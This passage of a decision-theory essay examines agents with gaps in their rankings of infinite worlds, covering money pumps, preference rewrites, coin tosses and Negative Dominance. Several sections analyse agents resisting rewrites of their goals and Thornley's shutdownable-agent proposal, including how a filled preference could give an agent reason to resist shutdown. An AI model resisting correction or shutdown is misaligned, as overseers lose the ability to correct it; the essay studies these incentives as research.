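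This partly supports each side. Wentworth and Lorell are right that refusing every exchange across a gap is a mistake, and the three remaining plans are exactly those that fit some strict order of the three worlds with E above E−. So an agent that avoids the mistake acts here as if its ranking were complete. But it doesn't have to apply the same order elsewhere. It could trade O for E here and E for O in the mirror case, whereas an agent whose values ranked E above O and O above E− would refuse to trade E for O.

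In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen asks Wentworth for an example of a commitment that a single agent, rather than a committee of negotiators, would strictly prefer to following Petersen's planning rule. The case of E, O and E− is not an example, because although the commitment is better than refusing both exchanges, Petersen's rule already excludes that. Wentworth expects that any bargain a committee would strike corresponds to a commitment a single agent would make, but says he has not worked out the mathematics.

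### When someone else does the optimising

Thornley's reply depends on the agent looking ahead while it trades. Wentworth and Lorell point out that their argument also applies to a short-sighted agent if something else, such as a designer, evolution or stochastic gradient descent, has shaped its preferences in advance. Stochastic gradient descent is the standard method of training neural networks, and it makes many small adjustments that improve a score. The agent doesn't need to notice what it is missing, because the designer or the training process responds to its results.

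Thornley agrees that a designer might complete an agent's preferences for this reason, and that training might make completion hard to avoid. But this differs from Omohundro's conclusion that capable agents would find and remove their own weaknesses. Here the agent may not notice any weakness, and whether its preferences become complete depends on what its designers want and how they train it.

Thornley also argues that a designer gains from completing the preferences only if some offers are more likely than others. In a version with infinite worlds, the agent must first choose between E− and O−. In one scenario, choosing O− leads to an offer of E, and in the other, choosing E− leads to an offer of O. The two scenarios are equally likely, and the short-sighted agent cannot tell which one it is in. Suppose it chooses E− with probability p. In the first scenario, it has probability p of ending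 up with E− when it could have had E. In the second, it has probability 1 − p of ending up with O− when it could have had O. The overall probability of missing the better version is 1/2 whatever p is, so giving the agent a preference between E− and O− does not help.

The designer could still gain by adding other preferences. Suppose the agent chooses at random between E− and O−, and then refuses the later offer because of a gap. It ends with E− or O−, each with probability 1/2. If the designer makes it accept E for O− and O for E−, it ends with each of the four worlds with probability 1/4. This is better because half of E−'s probability has moved to E and half of O−'s has moved to O. Thornley's example therefore gives the designer no reason to rank E− against O−, but it does give a reason to rank O above E−, which is enough to make the agent partial.

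If the first scenario has probability 0.6, the designer can reduce the chance of a missed improvement to 0.4 by making the agent always choose O−. This also makes E− and O impossible, so it shifts probability between worlds that the designer may not be able to compare. To reduce the chance further, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can follow the Caprice rule and keep the gaps in its ranking.

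Short-sighted agents with complete preferences can benefit from commitments too. Suppose an agent has pepperoni pizza, likes sausage more and mushroom less, and meets many vegetarians offering sausage in exchange for mushroom. The agent would do well to trade its pepperoni for mushroom and then the mushroom for sausage, but a short-sighted agent would make the first trade only if its designer had committed it to doing so. Thornley therefore suggests that Wentworth and Lorell's argument is more about the value of commitments for short-sighted agents than about preferential gaps.

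A designer may also want the gaps in an agent's ranking to remain. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long before shutdown. Thornley proves that, together with other conditions, this makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time, and argues that such an agent would be useful and still let people shut it down. The proposal does not concern infinite worlds, but a designer who valued impartiality between people could similarly leave E and O unranked and accept that the agent would miss some improvements.

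A training process cannot make that decision, and its effect depends on how it scores results. If it gives each outcome a single number, the scores already rank O against E and E−, and the agent will tend to learn that ranking whichever offers it meets. If the process instead leaves the same outcomes unranked as the agent does, and keeps a change only when the overall chances clearly improve, the ranking the agent learns depends on the offers it meets. Two copies of the same short-sighted agent, one trained on the first case and the other on the mirror case, would then learn opposite rankings of E and O, although their developers had used the same method and held the same values.

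## Accepting a new preference and keeping it for good

Training changes an agent's ranking without its consent, but a developer could also ask the agent first. Suppose an agent has a gap between E and O, and its developer offers to rewrite it so that it prefers O to E. The agent understands the offer and is free to refuse. The good reason agents usually have to refuse changes to what they want does not apply here.

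By contrast, the agent would refuse a rewrite that made it prefer E− to E, because it now prefers E and the rewritten agent would choose E− if it had to pick between the two. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their utility functions relies on this kind of reasoning. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised it for reinforcement learning in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

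A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so this result does not cover an agent with gaps in its ranking. But we can apply the same test by asking whether the agent, before the rewrite, would prefer an available alternative to any choice it would make afterward. It would not, provided the rewrite keeps every old strict preference and the choice is between certain outcomes. If the old ranking puts one available world above another, the new ranking does too, so the rewritten agent would not choose the lower one.

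For example, the rewrite might give the agent the order O, O−, E, E−, from best to worst. The agent will then choose O over E, and even O− over E, although the old ranking did not compare O or O− with E. It will never choose E− when it could have E, or O− when it could have O.

Thornley reached the same conclusion about gaps in general, and saw it as a problem for the proposal to use gaps to keep agents from resisting shutdown. If an agent let someone replace its gap between earlier and later shutdown with a preference for later shutdown, it would then have a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley acknowledged that goal protection gives the agent no reason to keep its gaps. He considered training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake, but would not want to rely on this.

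In the later paper on shutdownable agents, Thornley argues that money pumps give an agent that sticks to its plans no reason to fill its preference gaps in advance. This removes one reason to accept the rewrite, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to refuse.

### Easy to fill, hard to reopen

Suppose the agent, having no reason to resist the new preference, accepts it, and the developer later offers to restore the gap. If the gap were restored, the agent might pick E when it could have O. Because it now prefers O to E, it has the usual reason to protect its goals by resisting the change.

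On Thornley's definition, an agent lacks a preference between two options when it chooses between them at random. If it has a 1/2 chance of accepting each offer to add the missing preference, the chance that it still lacks one after ten offers is 1 in 1,024. Even if it accepts only one offer in twenty, the chance that it still lacks one after a hundred offers is about 0.6%. The first offer it accepts also determines which option it prefers. If that offer puts O above E, the agent would resist a later offer to put E above O, because that would reverse a preference.

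Whoever makes the first offer therefore has a good deal of influence, and can use it without overriding any of the agent's preferences. Sarah Raskoff raises a related objection to nudges, such as moving healthier food to where cafeteria diners will notice it. The objection is about respect for people's autonomy, and it starts from the observation that people often have incomplete preferences.

The asymmetry holds only if the agent can foresee how a rewrite would change its choices and judges those choices by its present preferences. If it judged them by the preferences it would have afterwards, it would not object to restoring the gap.

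The agent must also give some probability to facing a choice that the new preference would affect. If it were certain that it would never have to choose between E and O, or between any options whose ranking depends on theirs, adopting the preference would make no difference to any outcome. The agent would then accept it in return for the smallest benefit, such as curing one patient's headache, and would later agree to reverse it for an equally small one. If the relevant choices between infinite worlds are possible but very unlikely, the agent has only a weak reason to resist reversal, and a developer might overcome it by offering something the agent values more.

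Even if accepting the rewrite caused a small loss, the agent would not reliably refuse it and keep its gap. Suppose the agent expects to choose between E and O, and accepting the rewrite would lower person 1 to 0 in whichever world results. The agent will get O− if it accepts, and will pick E or O at random if it refuses. Accepting improves the chances of infinitely many people and worsens those of infinitely many others, so an agent that compares each person's chances has no preference between accepting and refusing.

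The argument also assumes that the agent is good at working out what to do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that imperfect optimisation can make an agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself, whereas limited knowledge does not cause future misalignment. An agent that optimises imperfectly might therefore lose its new preference for O by accident, or an old one such as the preference for E over E−.

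Finally, the agent must not habitually refuse every rewrite it doesn't positively prefer. Developers could try to train this habit, and it would keep the gaps open. But the agent would then also refuse a well-founded ranking of E and O, because it would have no preference for accepting that one either.

### Rewrites that an agent with gaps would refuse

Timothy Luke Williamson, a decision theorist at Columbia University, disagrees that agents with gaps in their preferences are indifferent to losing them. He argues that these agents will often prefer to keep their gaps, because filling them would lead the agents to choose between other options in ways that look bad from their current standpoint. A short version of the argument did not convince Thornley.

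If the rewrite keeps every strict preference, these bad choices could be choices between gambles, but not single choices between certain outcomes. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a consumer who can't decide whether to give up two oranges for four apples. Suppose the consumer also can't decide whether to give up two apples for four oranges, and a coin toss will determine which trade happens. On average, the toss brings one more apple and one more orange. The consumer would like one more of each, so one might expect them to prefer the toss to keeping what they have.

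Now suppose a rewrite ranks both trades below the consumer's present holdings. This fills two gaps and keeps every strict preference between definite amounts of fruit. But the consumer will now refuse the toss they previously wanted, so they had a reason to refuse the rewrite.

This supports Williamson, but only against rewrites that don't keep all of the agent's strict preferences between gambles. If the rewrite keeps them, the earlier proof also applies to gambles, and the agent doesn't disprefer any of the choices it would later make. So how often an agent will prefer to keep its gaps depends on how many preferences between gambles it has and how carefully someone designs the rewrite.

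An agent's past choices can also give it a reason to refuse a new preference. Suppose it has swapped E for O, and a developer then offers to rewrite its preferences so that it ranks E first, E− second and O last. The rewrite keeps the old preference for E over E−, but afterwards the agent would trade O for E− and end up with a worse world than it started with. Thornley's policy is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down, so the agent has a reason to refuse the rewrite if it applies that policy to what it will do afterwards.

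But the same policy gives the agent no reason to refuse the order O, E, E−. So the agent's memory does not prevent the gap from being filled. It only rules out some ways of filling it, and which ones depends on an arbitrary decision to swap E for O.

### Waiting for a better reason

An agent that is still learning has another reason to refuse. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will eventually find a good reason to rank one of E and O above the other, with either direction equally likely. If it accepts a permanent preference for O now, it has a 10% chance of being wrong forever. If it waits, it can adopt the right ranking once somebody finds it. In the meantime it can pick between the two worlds whenever it has to, although it may miss some of the gains from committing early.

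Waiting is valuable because the agent can fill a gap in its preferences more easily than it can reopen one. If both were equally easy, the agent could accept the new preference today and change its mind later.

This argument works only if the agent cares about having the ranking that the best reasons support. Amartya Sen distinguishes tentative incompleteness, where someone has not finished ranking the options, from assertive incompleteness, where someone holds that there is no ranking to find. If an agent is sure of both Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance, its incompleteness is assertive, since no new fact could lead it to rank E and O. But an agent that suspects one of the axioms is mistaken has a reason to wait, because it may later learn how to rank them.

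In economics, *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* models a person who leaves options open when in doubt. Under standard assumptions, if this person is even slightly indecisive, they never prefer a smaller set of options to a larger one that contains it. An agent like this would want to avoid a permanent rewrite of its preferences. But it also could not want to commit itself by removing options, as a smoker does by throwing away a packet of cigarettes.

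Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2021), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, argue that maintaining a gap is also unpleasant, and distinguish two forms of aversion to gaps. Suppose someone can choose between E, O and the uniform world, where everybody has 1. They will choose the uniform world, so being unable to compare E with O doesn't affect their choice. Someone with an intrinsic aversion would still value this set of options less because it contains a gap. Someone with an instrumental aversion would mind only if the gap affected the best options, as it would if the uniform world were unavailable.

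An agent with an intrinsic aversion would welcome the rewrite. An agent with an instrumental aversion would welcome it if it expected to face a choice between E and O with no better option available. Neither aversion follows from having gaps, so whether an AI system has one depends on its training. A developer who wants the agent to wait for better reasons should avoid rewarding it merely for having made up its mind.

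### Whether a fair coin keeps the agent impartial

An agent might also value impartiality for its own sake. It would then have a reason to refuse the rewrite, even if it objected to none of the resulting choices, because any way of completing its ranking treats some people as more important than others. This concern is narrower than valuing its whole pattern of preferences, since the agent could still let a developer fill any gap that an impartial ranking can fill. But if impartiality turned out to be a mistake, as some philosophers believe, the agent would resist that correction too.

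The developer could try to answer the objection by tossing a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent gets the order E, E−, O, O−, and if it lands tails, the agent gets O, O−, E, E−. In each of the four pairs that the old ranking leaves uncompared, both worlds then have an even chance of being ranked higher. Before the toss, nobody in these worlds has grounds to complain that the developer favours somebody else.

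A coin toss between E, O, E− and O, E, E− would be less fair. E and O would have equal chances of coming first, but O would always rank above E−, even though an exchange of welfare turns O into E− and E− into O. No impartial toss can put O between E and E−. It must put O above E half the time, and O is then above E− as well. If O also came between E and E− some of the time, it would rank above E− more than half the time. This is awkward for an agent that wants the benefits of committing early, because it had reason to adopt the order E, O, E− when it expected to start with E− or O.

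With a few more worlds, no random choice of a completion can be impartial:

1. Divide the population into three infinite groups. In world X, only the first group has welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. In Y only the second group has 1, and in Z only the third.
2. Let W be the world in which the first and third groups both have 1. W is better than X and better than Z by Strong Pareto.
3. Exchanging welfare between the first two groups turns X into Y and Y into X. We can also pair everyone in the second group with someone in the other two, and the exchange then turns W into Y and Y into W. An impartial procedure must therefore give X the same chance of beating Y as of losing to it, and likewise for W.
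4. Ties are impossible. Whenever X was at least level with Y, W would be above Y. If X and Y sometimes tied, W would beat Y more than half the time.
5. So X and W each rank above Y exactly half the time. Since W is above Y whenever X is, they must rank above Y on the same occasions. The same is true of Z and W. X and Z are therefore always on the same side of Y.
6. By the same reasoning, Y and Z are always on the same side of X, and X and Y are always on the same side of Z. But when three worlds stand in a strict order, one of them is in the middle, with the others on opposite sides.

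The coin therefore answers the objection only for an agent that ranks a small set of worlds. Even then, it makes only the procedure impartial, not the resulting ranking. Parents who toss a coin whenever their two children argue over the front seat treat them equally. If they tossed it once and gave the winner the front seat for life, the toss would be just as fair, but the loser could reasonably object to the arrangement. The agent could instead toss a new coin for each choice, but then it would be picking and would not need the rewrite.

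### How long the new preference would last

Even if an agent has a reason to resist reversing a preference, it might fail to protect that preference, or people might replace the agent. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill asks more generally whether events this century could permanently shape the future. A result is path-dependent if it depends on what happened earlier, and locked in if later events can no longer change it. MacAskill expects, though not confidently, that the variance in how valuable the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

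Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, lists six developments that could have such lasting effects:

- institutions that artificial general intelligence enforces
- a global concentration of power
- widespread settlement of space
- the first immortal beings
- widespread design of new beings
- the ability to change oneself in significant and lasting ways

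Several of these would help an arbitrary ranking of infinite worlds last. An AI system that can copy itself need not die, and one that can edit itself can remove its own doubts. If a government relied on such a system to enforce its constitution, the system's preference for O might influence decisions long after everyone had forgotten the rewrite. Those decisions could include which values to give a society that might last forever.

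Other considerations count against lock-in. A reader commenting on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, a forum version of the summary, argues that self-modification and the design of new beings lead to instability. An agent that can rewrite itself can make mistakes when it does. Another response, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, suggests that immortal beings may be more likely than mortals to learn from their mistakes, and so become much wiser over time.

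Learning from mistakes is less likely to help with infinite worlds, because no experience would show that a ranking was wrong. An agent that overestimates a drug can discover its error when patients fail to recover. But if it wrongly prefers O to E and brings about O, it will find exactly the people and welfare levels it expected. Even an immortal agent would never observe evidence against its preference.

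Philosophical arguments could still change the agent's mind. For example, it might accept Parfit's view of persons and stop caring whether the fortunate people are even-numbered or odd-numbered. But for this to happen, the agent would have to treat its preference as a judgement that could be mistaken. If it simply wants O more than E, it can agree that the preference is arbitrary and still want to keep it.

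A more serious possibility is that the preference is unstable, and the lack of feedback makes this more likely. An agent that damaged its ability to drive while rewriting itself would soon notice, but nothing in its ordinary work would reveal that it had accidentally swapped E and O in its ranking. The preference might therefore change many times instead of lasting forever. That would not make the agent impartial again, because a series of arbitrary complete rankings is no more impartial than a single one.

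*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also points out that reducing the variety of possible futures doesn't necessarily make the future better or worse on average. This applies strongly to E and O because, by the agent's original standards, a future governed by a preference for O is not worse than one governed by a preference for E. Total welfare therefore gives no reason to regret which preference the agent adopted. The losses are that the agent no longer treats people impartially and can no longer respond if someone finds a good reason to rank the worlds differently.

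A temporary commitment might avoid the second loss. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, discusses explicitly temporary commitments as one way for humanity to keep its options open. A developer could give the agent a preference for O that expires after ten years. The agent would have no objection to the expiry date before the rewrite but would have a reason to delete it afterwards, so the developer would need to store it where the agent could not change it.

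## A coin toss between two infinite worlds

A single risky choice can put pressure on the gaps in an agent's ranking, without any trades, advance commitments or rewrites. Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin that brings about E on heads and O on tails. If it declines, everyone will have welfare 0.4 for certain.

The toss gives each person an even chance of 1 or 0, so everyone's expected welfare is 0.5. If people could vote, and each wanted to maximize their own expected welfare, they would all vote for the toss. But the agent prefers neither possible result, E or O, to the sure world. In both, infinitely many people have 0.6 more than they would in the sure world and infinitely many have 0.4 less, so the sum preorder doesn't rank either one against the sure world.

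A preference for the toss therefore breaks Negative Dominance, the principle that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The principle is appealing because a lottery always ends in one of its outcomes. Here the agent will get either E or O, and it prefers neither to the world it gave up.

If the agent ranked E above the sure world, it could prefer the toss without breaking Negative Dominance, so it seems to have a reason to rank them. But it can't do so impartially. Suppose E is at least as good as the sure world. As in Goodman and Lederman's argument with four groups, Permutation Invariance then makes every world in which only one of the four groups has 1 at least as good as the sure world too. A lottery that gives those four worlds equal chances offers everyone an expected welfare of only 0.25,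 so an agent guided by expected welfare prefers the sure 0.4. Negative Dominance then requires it to prefer the sure world to one of the four, which is a contradiction. The opposite ranking leads to a similar contradiction if the four worlds are instead ones in which everyone outside one group has 1, since the lottery then offers everyone an expected 0.75.

### What the theorems cover

Harvey Lederman introduced Negative Dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Its main theorem concerns an agent that judges options on two scales, such as numbers of apples and oranges, and shows that five conditions cannot all hold:

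- Pareto: an option that is at least as high on both scales is at least as good.
- Converse Pareto: an option is at least as good only if it is at least as high on both scales.
- Unidimensional Expectations: a lottery whose outcomes differ on only one scale is exactly as good as its average.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions never changes how they rank.
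- Negative Dominance.

The theorem also holds for any larger finite number of scales. The paper does not discuss infinite populations, but the theorem applies exactly to one family of infinite worlds, in which all the even-numbered people share one level and all the odd-numbered people share another. The two levels serve as the two scales. Converse Pareto holds because the sum preorder never ranks a gain for one group against a loss for the other.

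Write 0.8/0.2 for the world where the even-numbered people have 0.8 and the odd-numbered 0.2. The sure world is then 0.4/0.4, and Lederman's proof, fitted to it, goes like this:

1. By Unidimensional Expectations, a toss between 0.8/0.4 and 0/0.4 is as good as the sure world. So is a toss between 0.4/0.8 and 0.4/0.
2. By Independence, a lottery that gives each of these four worlds a quarter chance is also as good as the sure world.
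3. Improve 0/0.4 to 0/0.8, and 0.4/0 to 0.8/0. Nobody loses, so by Pareto and Independence the lottery is now better than the sure world.
4. Two of its outcomes, 0.4/0.8 and 0/0.8, differ only for the even-numbered people and average 0.2/0.8. The other two average 0.8/0.2. By Independence, a toss between 0.2/0.8 and 0.8/0.2 is better than the sure world.
5. Neither 0.2/0.8 nor 0.8/0.2 is better than the sure world, which contradicts Negative Dominance.

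Unidimensional Expectations requires the agent to be neutral about risk when only one group is affected. Another theorem in the paper replaces this condition with weaker ones that allow for caution, so the argument also applies to cautious agents.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, do without averages altogether. They have since renamed the paper *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. It uses four assumptions:

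- Negative Dominance, in a slightly weaker form: if no outcome of one lottery is even at least as good as any outcome of another, the lottery is not better.
- Personal Good: suppose each possible person is equally likely to exist under either lottery. If one lottery gives everyone at least as high a chance of reaching any given quality of life, it is at least as good. If it also gives somebody a higher chance, it is better.
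- Small Improvements: if an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make it better or worse for one person without closing either gap.
- Richness: any finite group of possible people can have any combination of lives, and a lottery can give any finite set of outcomes any probabilities.

Together these rule out what the paper calls strong incomparability. Two patterns of welfare are strongly incomparable if replacing one with the other, in any part of the population, always produces an outcome that can't be compared with the original, no matter how well off everyone else is.

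Personal Good is silent about the toss against the sure 0.4, because the sure world gives each person a better chance of having at least 0.4. The argument needs a different pair of lotteries. Suppose there are two planets, Alpha and Beta, each with infinitely many people numbered from 0, and a fair coin decides how they fare:

| | Alpha, heads | Beta, heads | Alpha, tails | Beta, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
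| Matched toss | E | E | O | O |
| Mixed toss | E− | O | O | E |

Alpha's person 0 has a 50% chance of welfare 1 in the matched toss and no chance in the mixed one. Everyone else has a 50% chance in both. The matched toss is therefore better by Personal Good. Yet each of its outcomes is incomparable with each outcome of the mixed toss, because on at least one planet infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose. The only welfare levels are 0 and 1, so this incomparability follows from Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance alone.

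The theorem covers only finite populations, because Richness supplies only those. But a footnote extends the argument to infinite patterns, such as those of E and O. The extension is sound for an agent that uses the sum preorder, provided that infinite populations are among the possible outcomes. E and O are strongly incomparable under that preorder because people whose welfare doesn't change add nothing to the differences.

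### When the coin matters

Caspar Hare devised a puzzle known as opaque sweetening, in which an agent must choose between two gambles on the same coin. With infinite worlds it looks like this:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Full toss | E | O |
| Reduced toss | O− | E− |

One gamble stochastically dominates another if we can match every chance in the other gamble with an equal chance of something at least as good, and at least one match is an improvement. The full toss dominates the reduced toss because it offers a half chance of E in place of E− and a half chance of O in place of O−. A state-by-state comparison shows no advantage, however. The full toss gives E instead of O− on heads and O instead of E− on tails, and the agent cannot rank the worlds in either pair.

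Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, holds that an agent must reject any option that another stochastically dominates, so here it must choose the full toss. One argument for this view depends on relabelling the coin. If the reduced toss gave E− on heads and O− on tails, the full toss would be better however the coin landed. An agent that cares only about what it gets, not which side of the coin brings it, should value this relabelled toss the same as the original reduced toss.

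Francis and Gustafsson defend the relabelling step by introducing a third world, where everyone has 0 and nobody is better off than in E or in O. If a coin toss decides between E and this poor world, surely the agent needn't care which side brings which, since the agent can compare those two worlds. The same goes for O and the poor world. They then prove that the agent also needn't care which side brings E and which brings O, using transitivity and the principle that an agent may ignore states in which two gambles give the same result.

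Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits any act whose result is no worse than the alternatives in every state. The agent may therefore choose the reduced toss, and it may also keep the sure 0.4 when it could toss for E or O.

Hare argued that a sweetener, in his case a dollar, gives the agent a reason to take one gamble and no reason to take the other. Bales and colleagues reply with an example. A coin toss decides which of two boxes gets a suit-shop voucher and which gets a casual-clothes voucher. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the right-hand box gets the suit voucher, and a charity adds a free suit to each box. You would much rather have a suit and the casual voucher than anything that includes the suit voucher, so you should take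 the left-hand box. But if you count vouchers, suits and dollars separately, the boxes offer equal chances of everything except the dollar, which is a reason to take the right-hand box.

The story shows that we can't always value the parts of an outcome separately, because a suit is worth more to someone who also gets casual clothes. It is a weaker objection to the full toss, because under the sum preorder a gain to person 0 matters equally whatever happens to everyone else. The agent can therefore count the better chances of persons 0 and 1 separately.

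A second objection from Bales and colleagues is harder to answer. They notice that the requirement to take the sweetener disappears if the odds are slightly uneven. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the full toss gives E a 51% chance and O a 49% chance, while the reduced toss gives E− 49% and O− 51%. Infinitely many people have better prospects in each gamble, so neither stochastically dominates the other. An agent will rarely have exactly even odds for two infinite futures. The argument for the toss over a sure 0.4 allows much more uneven odds, because everyone still expects more than 0.4 as long as the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%.

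The objection was to Hare's own theory, prospectism, which permits an act if and only if it has the highest expected utility on some completion of the agent's preferences. Every completion ranks E above E− and O above O−, so prospectism also requires the full toss. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* calls the usual dominance arguments against prospectism too quick, though it criticises the theory on other grounds.

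Choosing the full toss doesn't violate Negative Dominance, because the agent prefers E to E−. So an agent can accept stochastic dominance, reject state-by-state comparison, and still face the conflict over the sure 0.4.

### Fifty patients and a 10% chance of infinity

Askell asks what an agent may do about the fifty sick people when it isn't sure that the universe is infinite. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the cure affects only the patients. In the remaining 10%, the cure also gives one infinite group welfare 1 instead of 0 and another 0 instead of 1.

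Comparing each person's prospects does not settle this choice, because each option gives infinitely many people better prospects and infinitely many others worse ones. Even very uneven odds may not settle it. If one act has a 90% chance of making an infinite group happy, and another has a 10% chance of making a different infinite group happy, adding up the differences in expected welfare still does not rank the two acts.

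The agent might compare the acts state by state, and cure the patients because this is better if the universe is finite and not worse if it is infinite. Askell shows that this rule, or any other that requires the cure, leads to a circle. Imagine two choices between curing and refusing, which differ only in who the affected people are:

| | Fifty patients | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
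| Cure A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cure B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three groups are infinite and are affected only if the universe is infinite. Suppose the agent must choose Cure A over Refusal A. Then it must also choose Cure B over Refusal B, because the two choices have the same structure. But Cure B might leave all of group 2 worse off than Refusal A would, and it can benefit only the fifty. Askell's principle of No Infinite Risks forbids an act that might make infinitely many people worse off and has no chance of making infinitely many better off. So the agent must choose Refusal A over Cure B and, for the same reason, Refusal B over Cure A. If permissibility is transitive, the agent can't be required to cure anyone.

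Most of these premises are hard to give up. Treating the A and B choices differently would make the agent's duties depend on exactly who the distant people are, and rejecting transitivity would leave it with no stable verdict. But No Infinite Risks is more doubtful than Askell allows. She argues that if we gave it up, what we may do would no longer depend on what our acts bring about. But the principle would also forbid a guaranteed cure for fifty people if it carried a one-in-a-trillion chance of harming infinitely many. An agent that ignored sufficiently small probabilities could reject No Infinite Risks and still care about consequences, although that reply doesn't work here because a 10% chance is too large to ignore.

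If the agent keeps all the premises, it may leave the fifty sick. The gaps in its ranking don't contradict a preference between gambles here, as they do in the coin toss. But a developer still has a reason to want the gaps filled, because an agent that favoured some of the distant people could treat the A and B choices differently and avoid the circle.

### What each way out costs

An agent that wants to keep the gaps in its ranking can give up Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson think it should. In their example, someone chooses between a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days' holiday and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays evenly would prefer the fixed package, even if she couldn't rank it against either result of the toss. Negative Dominance would require her to care about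 the overall ranking for its own sake, rather than just about money and holidays.

The example suits infinite worlds well because an impartial agent cares about people, not about the overall ranking itself. Tarsney and colleagues also consider rejecting Negative Dominance the most natural response for someone committed to gaps. They propose a weaker principle, on which one lottery is better than another only if every acceptable completion of the ranking puts some outcome of the first above some outcome of the second. The toss between E and O can meet this condition. Moving from the sure 0.4 to E changes each person's welfare by 0.6 or −0.4, and moving to O does the reverse, so the two changes together give everyone 0.2 more. A completion that adds up changes consistently cannot count both as losses, so it must rank E or O above the sure world, though which one will vary between completions.

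Many agents with these gaps will already have given up Negative Dominance. Goodman and Lederman argue that no impartial rule can rank E against the sure 0.4. Their argument uses Quasi-Independence, which they derive partly from the condition that two gambles are equally good if they give everyone the same expected welfare. That condition makes the toss as good as a certain 0.5 for everyone, and so better than the sure 0.4.

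Suppose an agent gives up the sure 0.4 for the toss and gets E. It has no preference between E and a world where everyone has 0.39. If it swaps, everyone ends up worse off than if it had never tossed the coin. This is a money pump whose first step the agent strictly prefers. Thornley's policy blocks it, so an agent that remembers what it has turned down can violate Negative Dominance without being exploited in this way.

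An agent could instead keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. Lederman constructs a consistent theory for two scales in which an agent values a lottery at its average only if all the outcomes are comparable. This agent prefers a toss between 1 for everyone and 0 for everyone to a certain 0.4, but does not prefer the toss between E and O to that 0.4, even though each person has the same chances in both tosses. The theory also implies that two gambles can each be as good as the sure world while a coin toss between them is not. Lederman concedes that the usual explanation for such failures, that people value a guaranteed minimum, doesn't seem to apply, and that the failures need a new justification. Independence is also one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the agent would have to violate a second axiom to defend violating the first.

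Rejecting Personal Good is a more direct way to resist the appeal to individual prospects. Tarsney and colleagues say that Ralf Bader, who noticed the same puzzle independently, would do this. A person gains nothing from how her life might have gone, so perhaps a lottery can't be good for her at all. Tarsney and colleagues also give an example in which Personal Good leads to trouble without any gaps. With probability 1/3, one person gets −1. With probability 2/9, that person gets 1 and two new people get −1. With probability 4/27, those three get 1 and four new people get −1, and so on. In each case, everyone not yet mentioned gets 0. Each person is twice as likely to get 1 as to get −1, yet the total is certain to be −1. Reversing all the signs makes everyone's prospects worse, but the total is then certain to be 1.

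This is good evidence that Personal Good fails for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. The tosses between E and O have only two outcomes, so an agent could restrict the principle instead of abandoning it. An agent that abandons it may refuse the matched toss on the two planets, even though that toss improves one person's chances and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

Finally, the agent can rank the worlds it had left unranked. If it ranks E above the sure 0.4 and O below, it can prefer the toss and satisfy Negative Dominance, but only by favoring the even-numbered people for no reason based on their welfare. It must still choose between Negative Dominance and Personal Good in the lottery with infinitely many outcomes. In each of those outcomes, only finitely many people have welfare other than 0, so the sum preorder already ranks the outcomes by their totals, and any completion of it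 keeps that ranking.

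## Complete rankings an agent could write down

No transitive ranking that compares E with O can satisfy both Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance, so an agent under pressure to compare them has to weaken at least one of these requirements. The mildest change is to replace Permutation Invariance with Finite Anonymity, a weaker form of impartiality which requires only that a world stay equally good when finitely many people exchange welfare. Turning E into O changes the welfare of infinitely many people, so Finite Anonymity doesn't restrict how the agent ranks that pair.

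In 1980 the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that there are complete and transitive rankings that satisfy Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity, but his proof does not describe any of them. Like most economists who work on the subject, Svensson wrote about an endless sequence of generations, but the mathematics is the same for numbered people.

### How the proof fills every gap

Svensson relied on an extension theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930. Suppose a transitive ranking leaves X and Y uncompared. We can put X above Y, as long as we also put everything at least as good as X above everything that Y is at least as good as. This can't create a cycle, because a cycle would require the original ranking to have Y at least as good as X, and it left the two uncompared.

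Among the four worlds E, O, E− and O−, Strong Pareto ranks only E above E− and O above O−. If we put E above O, then E also goes above O−. We can then put O above E−, and E− above O−, which gives the order E, O, E−, O−. If we had started by putting E− above O, that one decision would have fixed the whole order as E, E−, O, O−.

With infinitely many worlds, this process may never finish. Szpilrajn's theorem avoids this problem by using the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary selections at once without a rule for making them. The axiom implies that some extended ranking cannot be extended any further. That ranking must be complete, because if it left two worlds uncompared, we could extend it by ranking them.

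Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, give a short version of Svensson's proof:

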